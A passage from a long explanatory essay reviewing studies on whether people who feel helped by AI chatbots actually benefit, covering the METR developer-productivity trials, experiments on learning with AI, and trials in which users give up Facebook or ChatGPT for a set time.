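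Well-being after three weeks may also be a poor measure of career advice. Three weeks after handing in her letter, Ruth had no new job, and her score would probably have been low. The trial would have missed the job and the better sleep that came later. It also filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, so its results are of little use for estimating how often an unfiltered chatbot's advice does harm. Without the filter, just under 1 per cent of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

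### Coming to prefer an AI

People may become more willing to talk to an AI again even when they gain nothing measurable from the conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. Participants then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The shift towards AI also occurred among people who had asked for a human but been given an AI.

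The researchers then looked for the same effect in a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Fang and colleagues reported the trial's other results in 2025. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, and to either typing or speaking. Over the month, their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

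This shift doesn't mean the conversations were bad for them. Someone who learns that an AI is a patient listener has a reason to use it more. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. It would be more worrying if participants in the longer trials were giving up human conversations that would have helped them more, but we can't tell that from a stated preference.

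*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, found a similar change after only five days. The researchers asked 992 people to talk with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the AI had a memory of earlier conversations, one had a profile of the user based on a survey, and one had no information about the user. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose from day to day for all three versions. People who used the version with a memory or the one with no information became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but people who used the version with a survey profile did not.

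Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a survey profile seems more like a machine and so less of a substitute for a friend, but they didn't test this. They also had no group without an AI, so answering questions about relationships for five days may itself have changed people's comfort. They found no clear differences between the versions in whether participants regretted what they had shared or decided during the study, but five days is very little time to discover that sharing something was a mistake.

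Ratings also changed differently over time across the trials. Usefulness ratings rose over five days in this trial, while helpfulness ratings stayed level over four weeks for relationship-seeking versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial. People felt less understood by the AI each week in that trial, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial they came to feel more understood by the sycophantic and neutral AIs. The models, topics and questions differed, so we can't assume that users generally tire of chatbots or grow fonder of them.

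### A benefit that lasted two weeks

An AI can also benefit people after the conversation ends, as the therapy chatbot Therabot did compared with a waiting list. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) used a more demanding comparison to test Leon, a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

They asked employed adults in the UK and the United States to set three career goals for the next month. One group first talked to Leon for about 22 minutes about their background, what energised them and what mattered most to them. Another group spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions on much the same topics. A third group just typed in their goals. About two weeks later, people rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7.

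| | Talked to Leon | Written questions | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress after two weeks | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |

People who had talked to Leon made more progress than those with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations. They did not clearly do better than people who had answered the written questions, with a difference of 0.08. The trial had just over 100 people in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 or more, so Leon could still be modestly better than the questions.

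Immediately after the session, people also answered a standard satisfaction question on a scale from 0 to 10. Leon scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than the written questions, a much larger difference than the one in progress two weeks later. By then, the difference in satisfaction was no longer clear either. Anyone choosing between Leon and a questionnaire based on the first satisfaction scores would have picked an AI that was more enjoyable but perhaps no more effective.

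Yet across all three groups, satisfaction at the end of the session had a correlation of 0.30 with progress two weeks later. That is higher than the correlation for how specific people's goals were (0.14) or how accountable they felt for reaching them (0.19). Satisfaction explains about 9 per cent of the variation in progress. Because people reported their own progress, some of the correlation may reflect people who give high scores to everything. Still, it is direct evidence that people who liked a session more tended to get more done afterwards.

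Schimpf and colleagues think Leon's particular contribution was to make people feel answerable to someone. People who talked to Leon felt more accountable than those who answered the written questions, and people who felt more accountable tended to make more progress. Those who talked to Leon also set more specific goals. But they didn't make clearly more progress overall than the written-question group, so accountability and specific goals may matter less than the time both groups spent thinking about what they wanted.

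The analysis covers only 323 of the 517 people who entered the trial, because the others failed attention checks or didn't return. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, which makes it less likely that dropout produced the result. Those who dropped out might still have made less progress than those who came back. The benefit could also fade after two weeks, or depend on knowing that a follow-up is coming.

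### Paid, assigned and brief

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks. Ruth needed six months to find out what she had lost and gained by resigning, and Daniel's values changed over eight months. A trial of a few weeks can detect a change in mood or in how people feel about their friends, but it will miss most of the consequences of a decision about a job or a marriage. Models also change while researchers are studying them. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a version of GPT‑4o from November 2024.

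Most participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Payment kept dropout low, which makes the comparisons more trustworthy, but it also removed one of the most natural signs of dissatisfaction, which is quitting. People normally stop using a chatbot they find tiresome, but a participant who is paid a bonus for finishing the session completes it and gives it a lower score.

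The researchers also decided which AI people used, how often, and usually what they talked about. This lets them attribute differences to the AI, but the effects may not be the same for people who choose to use one. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people rated support from an AI above support from a stranger mainly when they had asked for the AI. A separate AI model rated the replies equally empathetic whether or not people had got their choice, so the difference was probably in how people received them. Trials that assign an AI to everyone may therefore underestimate how much willing users enjoy it. They may also miss harm to the small number who would talk to it for hours, since nobody in these trials was asked to do that.

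Most of the effects were small, at most around 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations for outcomes measured after the conversations had ended. Millions of people use chatbots, so a small average effect could still matter, especially if it is concentrated in a few of them. But nearly all the later outcomes were people's own reports of their feelings, friendships or progress. Someone who enjoyed an AI may think she has achieved more than she has, and that optimism would raise both her rating of the AI and her reported outcome. Performance tests avoid this problem because a researcher can mark the work without relying on her opinion of it.

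## Feeling helped compared with measured performance

Suppose Ruth uses a chatbot to prepare the monthly accounts at her new job and says it saves her an hour. Her employer could check this by timing her with and without it. The answer wouldn't depend on what she values, as it partly does when we ask whether the March conversation was good for her. When researchers can time or mark the work, they can find out whether people who feel helped by an AI are right.

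### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known test of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help.

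Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24 per cent. After finishing all 246 tasks, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

They could usually tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Experts in economics and machine learning, who only read a description of the trial, were even less accurate, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 per cent.

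Screen recordings show where some of the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for replies and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted the changes and solved it himself.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The developers knew their projects very well, and they seem to have lost more time on familiar kinds of tasks. The projects were also large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and developers said the AI performed poorly in such projects. Someone starting a small project or working in an unfamiliar one might have saved time with the same tools.

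### Why finishing the work didn't correct the estimate

The developers made their second estimate after weeks of using the tools, but it was only four points lower than their forecast. They had even recorded most of the evidence against it themselves, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from the times that developers reported for each task. (The lengths of the screen recordings gave a similar answer.)

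The developers knew how every task had turned out. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times to see whether AI had saved any. A buyer in the simulated shop described earlier can discover a mistake without such a comparison, just by finding out that the television isn't 8K.

Careful records wouldn't have helped any one developer much either, because each completed only about 15 tasks, which varied a lot in length. If the uncertainty in the combined result is a guide, one person's records would be compatible with AI doing anything from cutting task time by about a third to more than doubling it. People who can learn so little from their own experience have no strong reason to change their initial opinion, and these developers had started out optimistic.

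Becker and colleagues think that the developers' optimism about the AI may also have led them to use it too much, since someone who noticed that it was slowing her down could have stopped using it.

### A second trial with newer tools

METR began another experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer tasks on their own. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

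METR believes that the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where people expected AI to help most. Pay of $50 an hour instead of $150 may have discouraged others. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

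The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to newer tools, but this experiment does not show how much time they save or whether developers have become better at estimating the savings. METR mentions that some developers reported very large savings, but it gives no average to compare with the measured times. If the tools have improved enough, a developer who wrongly thought in early 2025 that AI saved her 20 per cent of her time could make the same estimate today and be right without having become better at estimating.

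### Practising with AI and working without it

People can also do a task well with AI and learn little from it. Researchers measure this by testing everyone afterwards without the AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers.

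An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse when they later worked alone. Students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice, and its safeguards removed most of the later harm. But, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, avoiding harm isn't the same as learning more. These students showed no clear gain when they worked alone, so a teacher who saw only their practice scores would have greatly overestimated what GPT Tutor had taught them. When Bastani and colleagues surveyed the students, those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the test, although they hadn't, and those with GPT Base didn't think they had done worse or learned less.

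Even a few minutes of AI help may affect how people perform without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT‑5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the AI each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the solution by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and skipping or answering wrongly did not affect their pay.

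The people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent. Those who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. But the comparison was flawed, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions.

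In the second experiment, everyone took an ability test before the AI appeared. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the final questions, compared with 77 per cent for those who hadn't. This gap, about 0.2 standard deviations, was smaller than in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping (10 per cent compared with 7) could easily have been due to chance. The gaps were larger in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, where people who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the final questions, compared with 89 per cent for those who hadn't, and skipped 8 per cent, compared with 1. So there is fairly consistent evidence that people did worse alone after using AI, but less consistent evidence that they gave up more easily.

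How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may already have been more interested in the problems. Participants also took the test immediately, so the gap might have closed within hours.

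### A trial in which students learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI raised students' test scores. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70 per cent of the students with access used it. Everyone then took a test without help. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

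A week later, the students took another test without advance notice. The AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, although the confidence interval just includes zero. Their essays that day, also written without AI, were slightly better too, with similar uncertainty.

Cheating may explain part of the first result, because students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the immediate test. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the method used to identify them. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later.

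Several differences in design could explain why this trial and the others disagree:

- **What the AI replaced.** Solving problems is how people practise maths, so an AI that supplies the answers takes away the practice. The Middlebury students were trying to understand something new, and they most often asked the AI to explain concepts. They spent less of their time writing than the other group and more of it reading and searching.
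- **Reasons to learn.** Each correct answer earned the Middlebury students a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whether or not they learned anything.
- **Time.** The Middlebury students had little else to do in the laboratory, and those with AI studied for about as long as those without. At home they might have finished early.

The last difference matters a lot outside the laboratory. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), who both work for the publisher McGraw Hill, analysed millions of records from ALEKS, an online maths program. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time fell by 26.9 per cent on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot. Using problems with interactive graphs, which are harder to paste, as a comparison, the researchers conclude that students also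 learned less. They note that in surveys, students report little change in how they study. The study isn't a randomised trial, but it suggests that students often use AI to save time, something Contractor and Reyes' design largely prevented.

No single trial has varied all these conditions, so it isn't clear which matters most. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average doesn't show what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot as they please.

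### What people felt and what researchers measured

The Middlebury students' feelings understated the benefit of AI, whereas the developers' feelings overstated it. The session raised the control group's rating of their own knowledge from about 1.6 to 4.8 out of 10. Students with AI learned roughly a quarter more, judging by the immediate test, so if their ratings had risen in proportion, they would have been about 0.9 points higher than the control group's. Instead they were 0.1 points lower, and the confidence interval (−0.5 to 0.3) rules out a difference as large as 0.9. Anyone relying on these ratings would have concluded that AI made no difference.

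Yet 88 per cent of those who used AI said it had helped with the task. This was probably true for most of them in at least one sense, because the AI group also wrote better essays while they had it. "Helpful" could mean that it improved the essay or that it improved the student's understanding, and AI can do one without the other. A few students mostly had the AI write for them. Their essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's at first, but no better a week later when they wrote alone.

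| Study | What people felt or believed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | AI had cut the time tasks took by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer |
| METR's second trial, late 2025 | Some reported very large savings, but there is no average | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, both uncertain |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Did not think they had learned less or done worse in the test | 48% better in practice, 17% worse alone |
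| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Thought they had done better in the test | 127% better in practice, most of the later harm removed |
| Liu and colleagues | – | Final problems solved alone: 57% compared with 74%, 71% with 77%, and 76% with 89% |
| Contractor and Reyes | No more knowledgeable than the control group; 88% of AI users found it helpful | 7.2 points higher on the first test, 3.9 points higher a week later |

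(The dash means that Liu and colleagues' main text gives no measure of whether people felt helped.)

Experience seemed to make the Middlebury students more realistic. After the second test, they estimated how much access to AI had raised their scores, or would have raised them. Those who had worked without AI guessed 25.5 points on average, while those allowed to use it guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9. They had just learned how much they could remember without help, whereas the developers never had a comparable test of their own speed. But the measured effect is uncertain, with an interval from about zero to 8 points, and the average guess can be close even if most individual guesses are wrong.

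### When people prefer the easier way

A developer might say that she doesn't use AI to save time, and it isn't irrational to accept slower work because it feels easier. One participant in the METR trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. 69 per cent of the developers continued to use Cursor after the trial, and Becker and colleagues think the developers were probably getting something valuable from it. Middlebury students' enjoyment was also about 0.6 points out of 10 higher with access to AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

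This is a reasonable defence of using AI, but it doesn't make the developers' estimate correct, because the researchers asked them about time. A developer who knows a task will take 119 minutes instead of 100 and still prefers to use AI is choosing ease over speed. One who thinks it will take 80 minutes doesn't know she is giving up speed. Both would have continued to use Cursor, so we can't tell from continued use which kind of developer someone was.

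To distinguish a preference from a mistake, a researcher should ask the developer separate questions about how long the work took, how tiring it was and how good the result is. The researcher could then tell the developer what the trial measured and let her choose whether to use AI for the next task. If she believes the figures and still chooses AI, ease is probably worth the extra time to her. If she changes her mind, her earlier choice depended on the mistake. The researcher should also explain how uncertain the figures are for any one person, because the developer may otherwise replace one unfounded belief with another.

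AI that makes a developer's work easier may still create problems for other people. The developers in the first trial earned $150 an hour, so slower work didn't reduce their hourly pay, but it would cost an employer more. Colleagues may also have more work to do. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites figures from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers appeared to produce more, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than their output. These figures don't come from a randomised trial, so they can't show that AI caused the extra bugs. Still, a developer could be right that AI has made her own work easier without knowing how much work it has added for others.

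When people use AI to learn, researchers need to know what each person wanted before the session began. An adult doing fraction problems for a few dollars may lose nothing she cares about by copying the answers or skipping the hard problems. A student who has to pass an exam without AI loses something important by doing the same, even if she enjoyed the practice and got every answer right. Researchers could ask both beforehand whether they want to finish the exercise or be able to do a similar one alone next month. A student who wants only to finish may later wish she had learned more, so her answer shouldn't be the only standard.

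Even accurate answers about speed can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a difference because people use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might make an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

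One of METR's questions therefore asks how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI. This is closer to what an employer wants to know, but people still have to guess what would have happened without AI, which the 16 developers did badly. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too low.

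## Experiments in which people give up AI

The people METR surveyed had to guess how they would have worked without AI. Researchers can instead observe what happens by paying people to stop using it. In a deactivation experiment, they randomly choose some users of a technology to give it up for a set time, then compare them with users who keep it. Economists first used this design to study social media, and in 2026 a team based mainly at Stanford University used it to study ChatGPT.

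These experiments can measure how much money people want in exchange for giving up AI, and how they do without it. The two measures can conflict, because someone may demand a lot of money to give up a product and then do better without it.

### How to find out someone's price

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Economists use it to value free products because they can't infer from a price of zero what those products are worth to people. A person's consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to her and what she pays for it. If she pays nothing, her willingness to accept is an estimate of that surplus.

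Suppose Ruth would need $60 to go without AI for two weeks. If a researcher asks for her price, she might say $200 in the hope of getting it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, addressed this problem with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964. In the simplest form of the procedure, Ruth would state the lowest payment she would take, and a computer would draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her answer, she has to stop using AI and receives the offer, which may be more than she asked for. If the offer is lower, she keeps using AI and gets nothing.

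Her answer determines whether she takes the offer but not its size, so she does best by telling the truth. If she says $90 and the computer offers $75, she misses a payment she would have been glad to accept. If she says $40 and it offers $50, she must give up AI for $10 less than it is worth to her.

This gives Ruth a reason to be honest, but her answer can still be wrong if she misjudges what two weeks without AI would be like. Her answer also depends on what the researcher asks her to give up. She might accept a very small payment to stop using ChatGPT if she could switch to another chatbot, but want a lot more to stop using all of them.

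### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested the effects of giving up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who deactivated their accounts spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported higher well-being. They used Facebook much less after the experiment.

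Going without Facebook led people to value it less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues suggest that traditional measures of consumer surplus may therefore be too high. If participants missed Facebook less than they had expected, their later valuations were better informed. But the break may also have weakened a habit, in which case both valuations could have been right when they were made.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people before the break to predict their price after it. Someone who wants $100 now and correctly predicts that she will want only $70 in a month understands her habit. If she predicts $100 but then wants $70, she has learned something about Facebook or about herself.

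*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger study, which academics ran with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 presidential election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week, and randomly assigned 27 per cent to stop for six weeks and the rest for only one. Because both groups knew the study was about giving up social media and had deactivated an account, a difference between them was less likely to come from trying to please the researchers.

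Giving up Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which did not meet the researchers' standard of evidence after they corrected for testing many outcomes. Either effect would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile.

The researchers also tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes because about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram did not clearly reduce their phone use. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing Facebook or Instagram mostly with other apps. Its small effects might have been larger if participants had spent the time with friends. Fewer than 1 per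 cent of the people Meta invited completed the study, so people who would never consider stopping probably had little influence on the result.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who, for at least a month, had used ChatGPT as their main AI assistant for at least 15 minutes a day. Participants also had to use Chrome and be willing to go without AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

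A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which included those on other devices, so the researchers could tell if someone used ChatGPT on a phone. For other companies' phone apps, they relied mostly on what participants told them. People who kept to the two-week break earned an extra $80, while those who kept to the one-day break earned $5.71.

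Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4 per cent of participants. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes.

The researchers surveyed both groups before the break, four times during the two weeks, and again two weeks after it ended. On most other days of the break, participants reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working. The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, adjusting for each group's starting point.

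| Measure | Difference in standard deviations | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | Yes, but narrowly |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of people interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, but narrowly |
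| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Emotional state two weeks after the break | +0.08 | No |
| General well-being two weeks after the break | +0.07 | No |

Emotional state and general well-being did not clearly change during the break either. As the break went on, the two-week group socialised for longer than the one-day group, but the average difference over the whole break could be due to chance.

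At the end of the break, 41.5 per cent of written responses from the two-week group described better social interactions, 42.3 per cent described little or no change, and 8.8 per cent described worse or mixed interactions. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues rather than use ChatGPT, but only 7.7 per cent of responses explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI. Another 9.2 per cent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

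Zhao and colleagues think AI may remove the small exchanges that come with asking people for help. They found that people who socialised more and were more satisfied with their socialising one week into the break tended to be less lonely at the end. This fits their explanation, but they randomly assigned only the break, so people who were already becoming less lonely for another reason may also have socialised more.

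After people stopped using ChatGPT, loneliness fell more among those who had been using it for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. If AI reduced contact with others simply by taking up time, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most from stopping. The pattern fits better with people gradually losing the habit of asking others. However, early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

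### How much to trust the loneliness result

The researchers required people to agree to give up AI for $40 a week before randomly assigning them to groups. The requirement therefore doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, but it does limit whom the results describe. Someone who needed AI to keep her job would probably have refused, and someone who already suspected that ChatGPT was isolating her may have welcomed the chance to stop.

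Uneven dropout is a more serious problem. By the end of the break, 25.7 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14.1 per cent of the two-week group. In the larger Facebook and Instagram study, the gap was only about two percentage points. The two-week group had more reason to stay, with $80 at stake rather than $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were doing well and were busy with other things, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was.

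A rough estimate of how much this could matter assumes that the two groups would have lost the same kinds of people if their dropout rates had been equal. The one-day group lost nearly 12 percentage points more, and these extra dropouts would make up about 14 per cent of a fair comparison group. To produce the whole effect of 0.10, their loneliness would have had to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed, which seems unlikely. But a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would make the result no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

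Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in two ways and got similar estimates. Both methods use what people reported before they left, so neither can correct for something that happened afterwards, such as a new relationship.

The loneliness result is fragile because it only narrowly met the usual cut-off for statistical significance. If giving up AI made no difference to loneliness, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 2.8 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from this figure runs from about −0.19 to −0.01. The researchers made separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state in advance, but did not adjust for testing both. A standard correction for two tests would raise the 2.8 per cent to 5.6 per cent, just above the conventional limit of 5 per cent.

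They also departed from their preregistered analysis, which was to compare people's answers before the break with their answers at the end. Their main analysis instead used every survey wave, which makes better use of the data but gives researchers more freedom to choose a favourable method after seeing the results. The preregistered comparison found an effect of similar size in the same direction, so the change probably didn't create the effect. An independent trial that followed one fixed plan would be more convincing than further analysis of this one.

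Participants also knew how long they had given up AI for and may have guessed what the researchers expected, which could have affected their answers. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending less time using AI than the one-day group reported, by 0.43 standard deviations. But records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no clear difference. The records cover only some participants and only ChatGPT, and the estimates are imprecise, so people's reports of their overall AI use may have been accurate. They may instead have exaggerated how much they had changed, and they could have done the same when they reported how many people they had met.

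On the other hand, if participants had been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, they would probably have reported feeling happier too, and they didn't clearly do so. They could still have exaggerated about their social lives.

The larger effect at the follow-up is uncertain. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered it, and the confidence interval around −0.16 runs from roughly −0.30 to −0.03. That range includes the estimate from during the break, so we can't conclude that the benefit grew. There was no clear change in emotional state, but we can't rule one out. The follow-up estimate was 0.08, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.22, which includes zero but also an effect several times the size of Facebook's.

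OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants but had no role in designing, analysing or publishing the study. The trial makes it more likely than not that two weeks without AI made these people slightly less lonely. Establishing the size of the effect would require a larger trial with more even dropout across groups.

### What a short break disrupts

Zhao and colleagues found no clear change in working time and concluded that people didn't socialise at the expense of their work. But they measured hours, and someone can work the same hours and get less done.

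*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, asked ten heavy users of language models, mostly students, to give them up for four working days. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and were interviewed afterwards for about an hour. The study had no comparison group and the researchers sought people who depended on AI, so it can't show how common the participants' experiences are.

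Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI, and some became anxious or worked overtime. One participant put tasks off until the study was over and stopped trying to write perfect English in messages to her professor. Someone who postpones her work for two weeks may have more time for her friends, but she has to catch up in the third week. To find out whether AI users can get their work done and still have time for friends, a researcher would need to measure the quantity and quality of their work, and keep measuring after they start using AI again.

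Postponed work makes a short break from AI look better than life without AI would be, but other disruptions make the break look worse. Suppose Ruth gives up AI just before her first month-end at the new job. She stays late because she hasn't built a spreadsheet to check the accounts or got used to asking a colleague for help. After six months without AI, she would probably have done both. A two-week experiment includes the difficulty of adjusting but ends before she gets most of the benefit.

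Some participants in the KAIST study hesitated to ask people for help. One feared being called a "finger prince", a Korean expression for someone who bothers people with questions he could easily look up. But when participants had to ask someone because they couldn't use AI, some found the person more helpful. Another participant thought that colleagues would talk to each other more if the study lasted a year. The growing difference in socialising in Zhao and colleagues' trial is consistent with this, though two weeks is too short to show whether the difference would have lasted.

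Skills take even longer to rebuild than habits of asking. One junior developer in the KAIST study called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and blamed copying code to and from AI without understanding it. If he had never used AI, he might have found the bug, so losing AI is different for him from never having had it. The experiment measures the effect of losing AI, but someone deciding whether to start using it needs to know what would happen if they never did.

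Participants also valued understanding their work better when working without AI, and several felt more strongly that the results were their own. One researcher concluded from the break that she didn't need to learn to code without AI, since coding wasn't central to her job. She might use AI just as much afterwards and still have gained from the experiment, because she now had a reason for using it.

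People's choices about when to take part can also cause a study to miss the largest losses from giving up AI. A biology and engineering student said she would not have joined the KAIST study if she had had a coding assignment due. Developers in METR's second trial similarly kept some tasks out of it. Researchers measuring dependence on AI may therefore observe people in the weeks when they depend on it least.

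### When AI disappears for everyone

An outage avoids this problem because people don't choose whether to take part. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company whose network many websites depend on, disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT. Users lost access even if they had a deadline that day, and they weren't paid for going without it. Oh and colleagues note that news coverage of the outage showed how heavily workers had come to rely on AI.

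Economists call an event like this a natural experiment if it affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. The Cloudflare failure is hard to use this way because it also affected other services. If an office produced less that day, the cause might have been a broken booking system or customer database. A fault that affected only one AI company would be easier to interpret, although its users could switch to another chatbot.

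A researcher could compare people who were using AI when it failed with similar people in a time zone where it was night. This would measure the effect of losing AI without warning, which is mostly the disruption to their work. Few people can find a mentor or relearn a skill in an afternoon, so an outage of a few hours gives little information about loneliness and may greatly overstate how much output people would lose if they had time to prepare.

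A government ban can last longer than an experiment. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 also affected people who would never have joined an experiment. Because it applied to the whole country, it could in principle show what happens when someone's colleagues and competitors lose access too. Researchers would have to check how many people used other AI systems or disguised their location to get around the ban, and allow for anything else that changed in Italy but not in neighbouring countries at the time. Even a well-measured effect from 2023 might not apply today, because people use ChatGPT more widely now.

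### Products people wish nobody had

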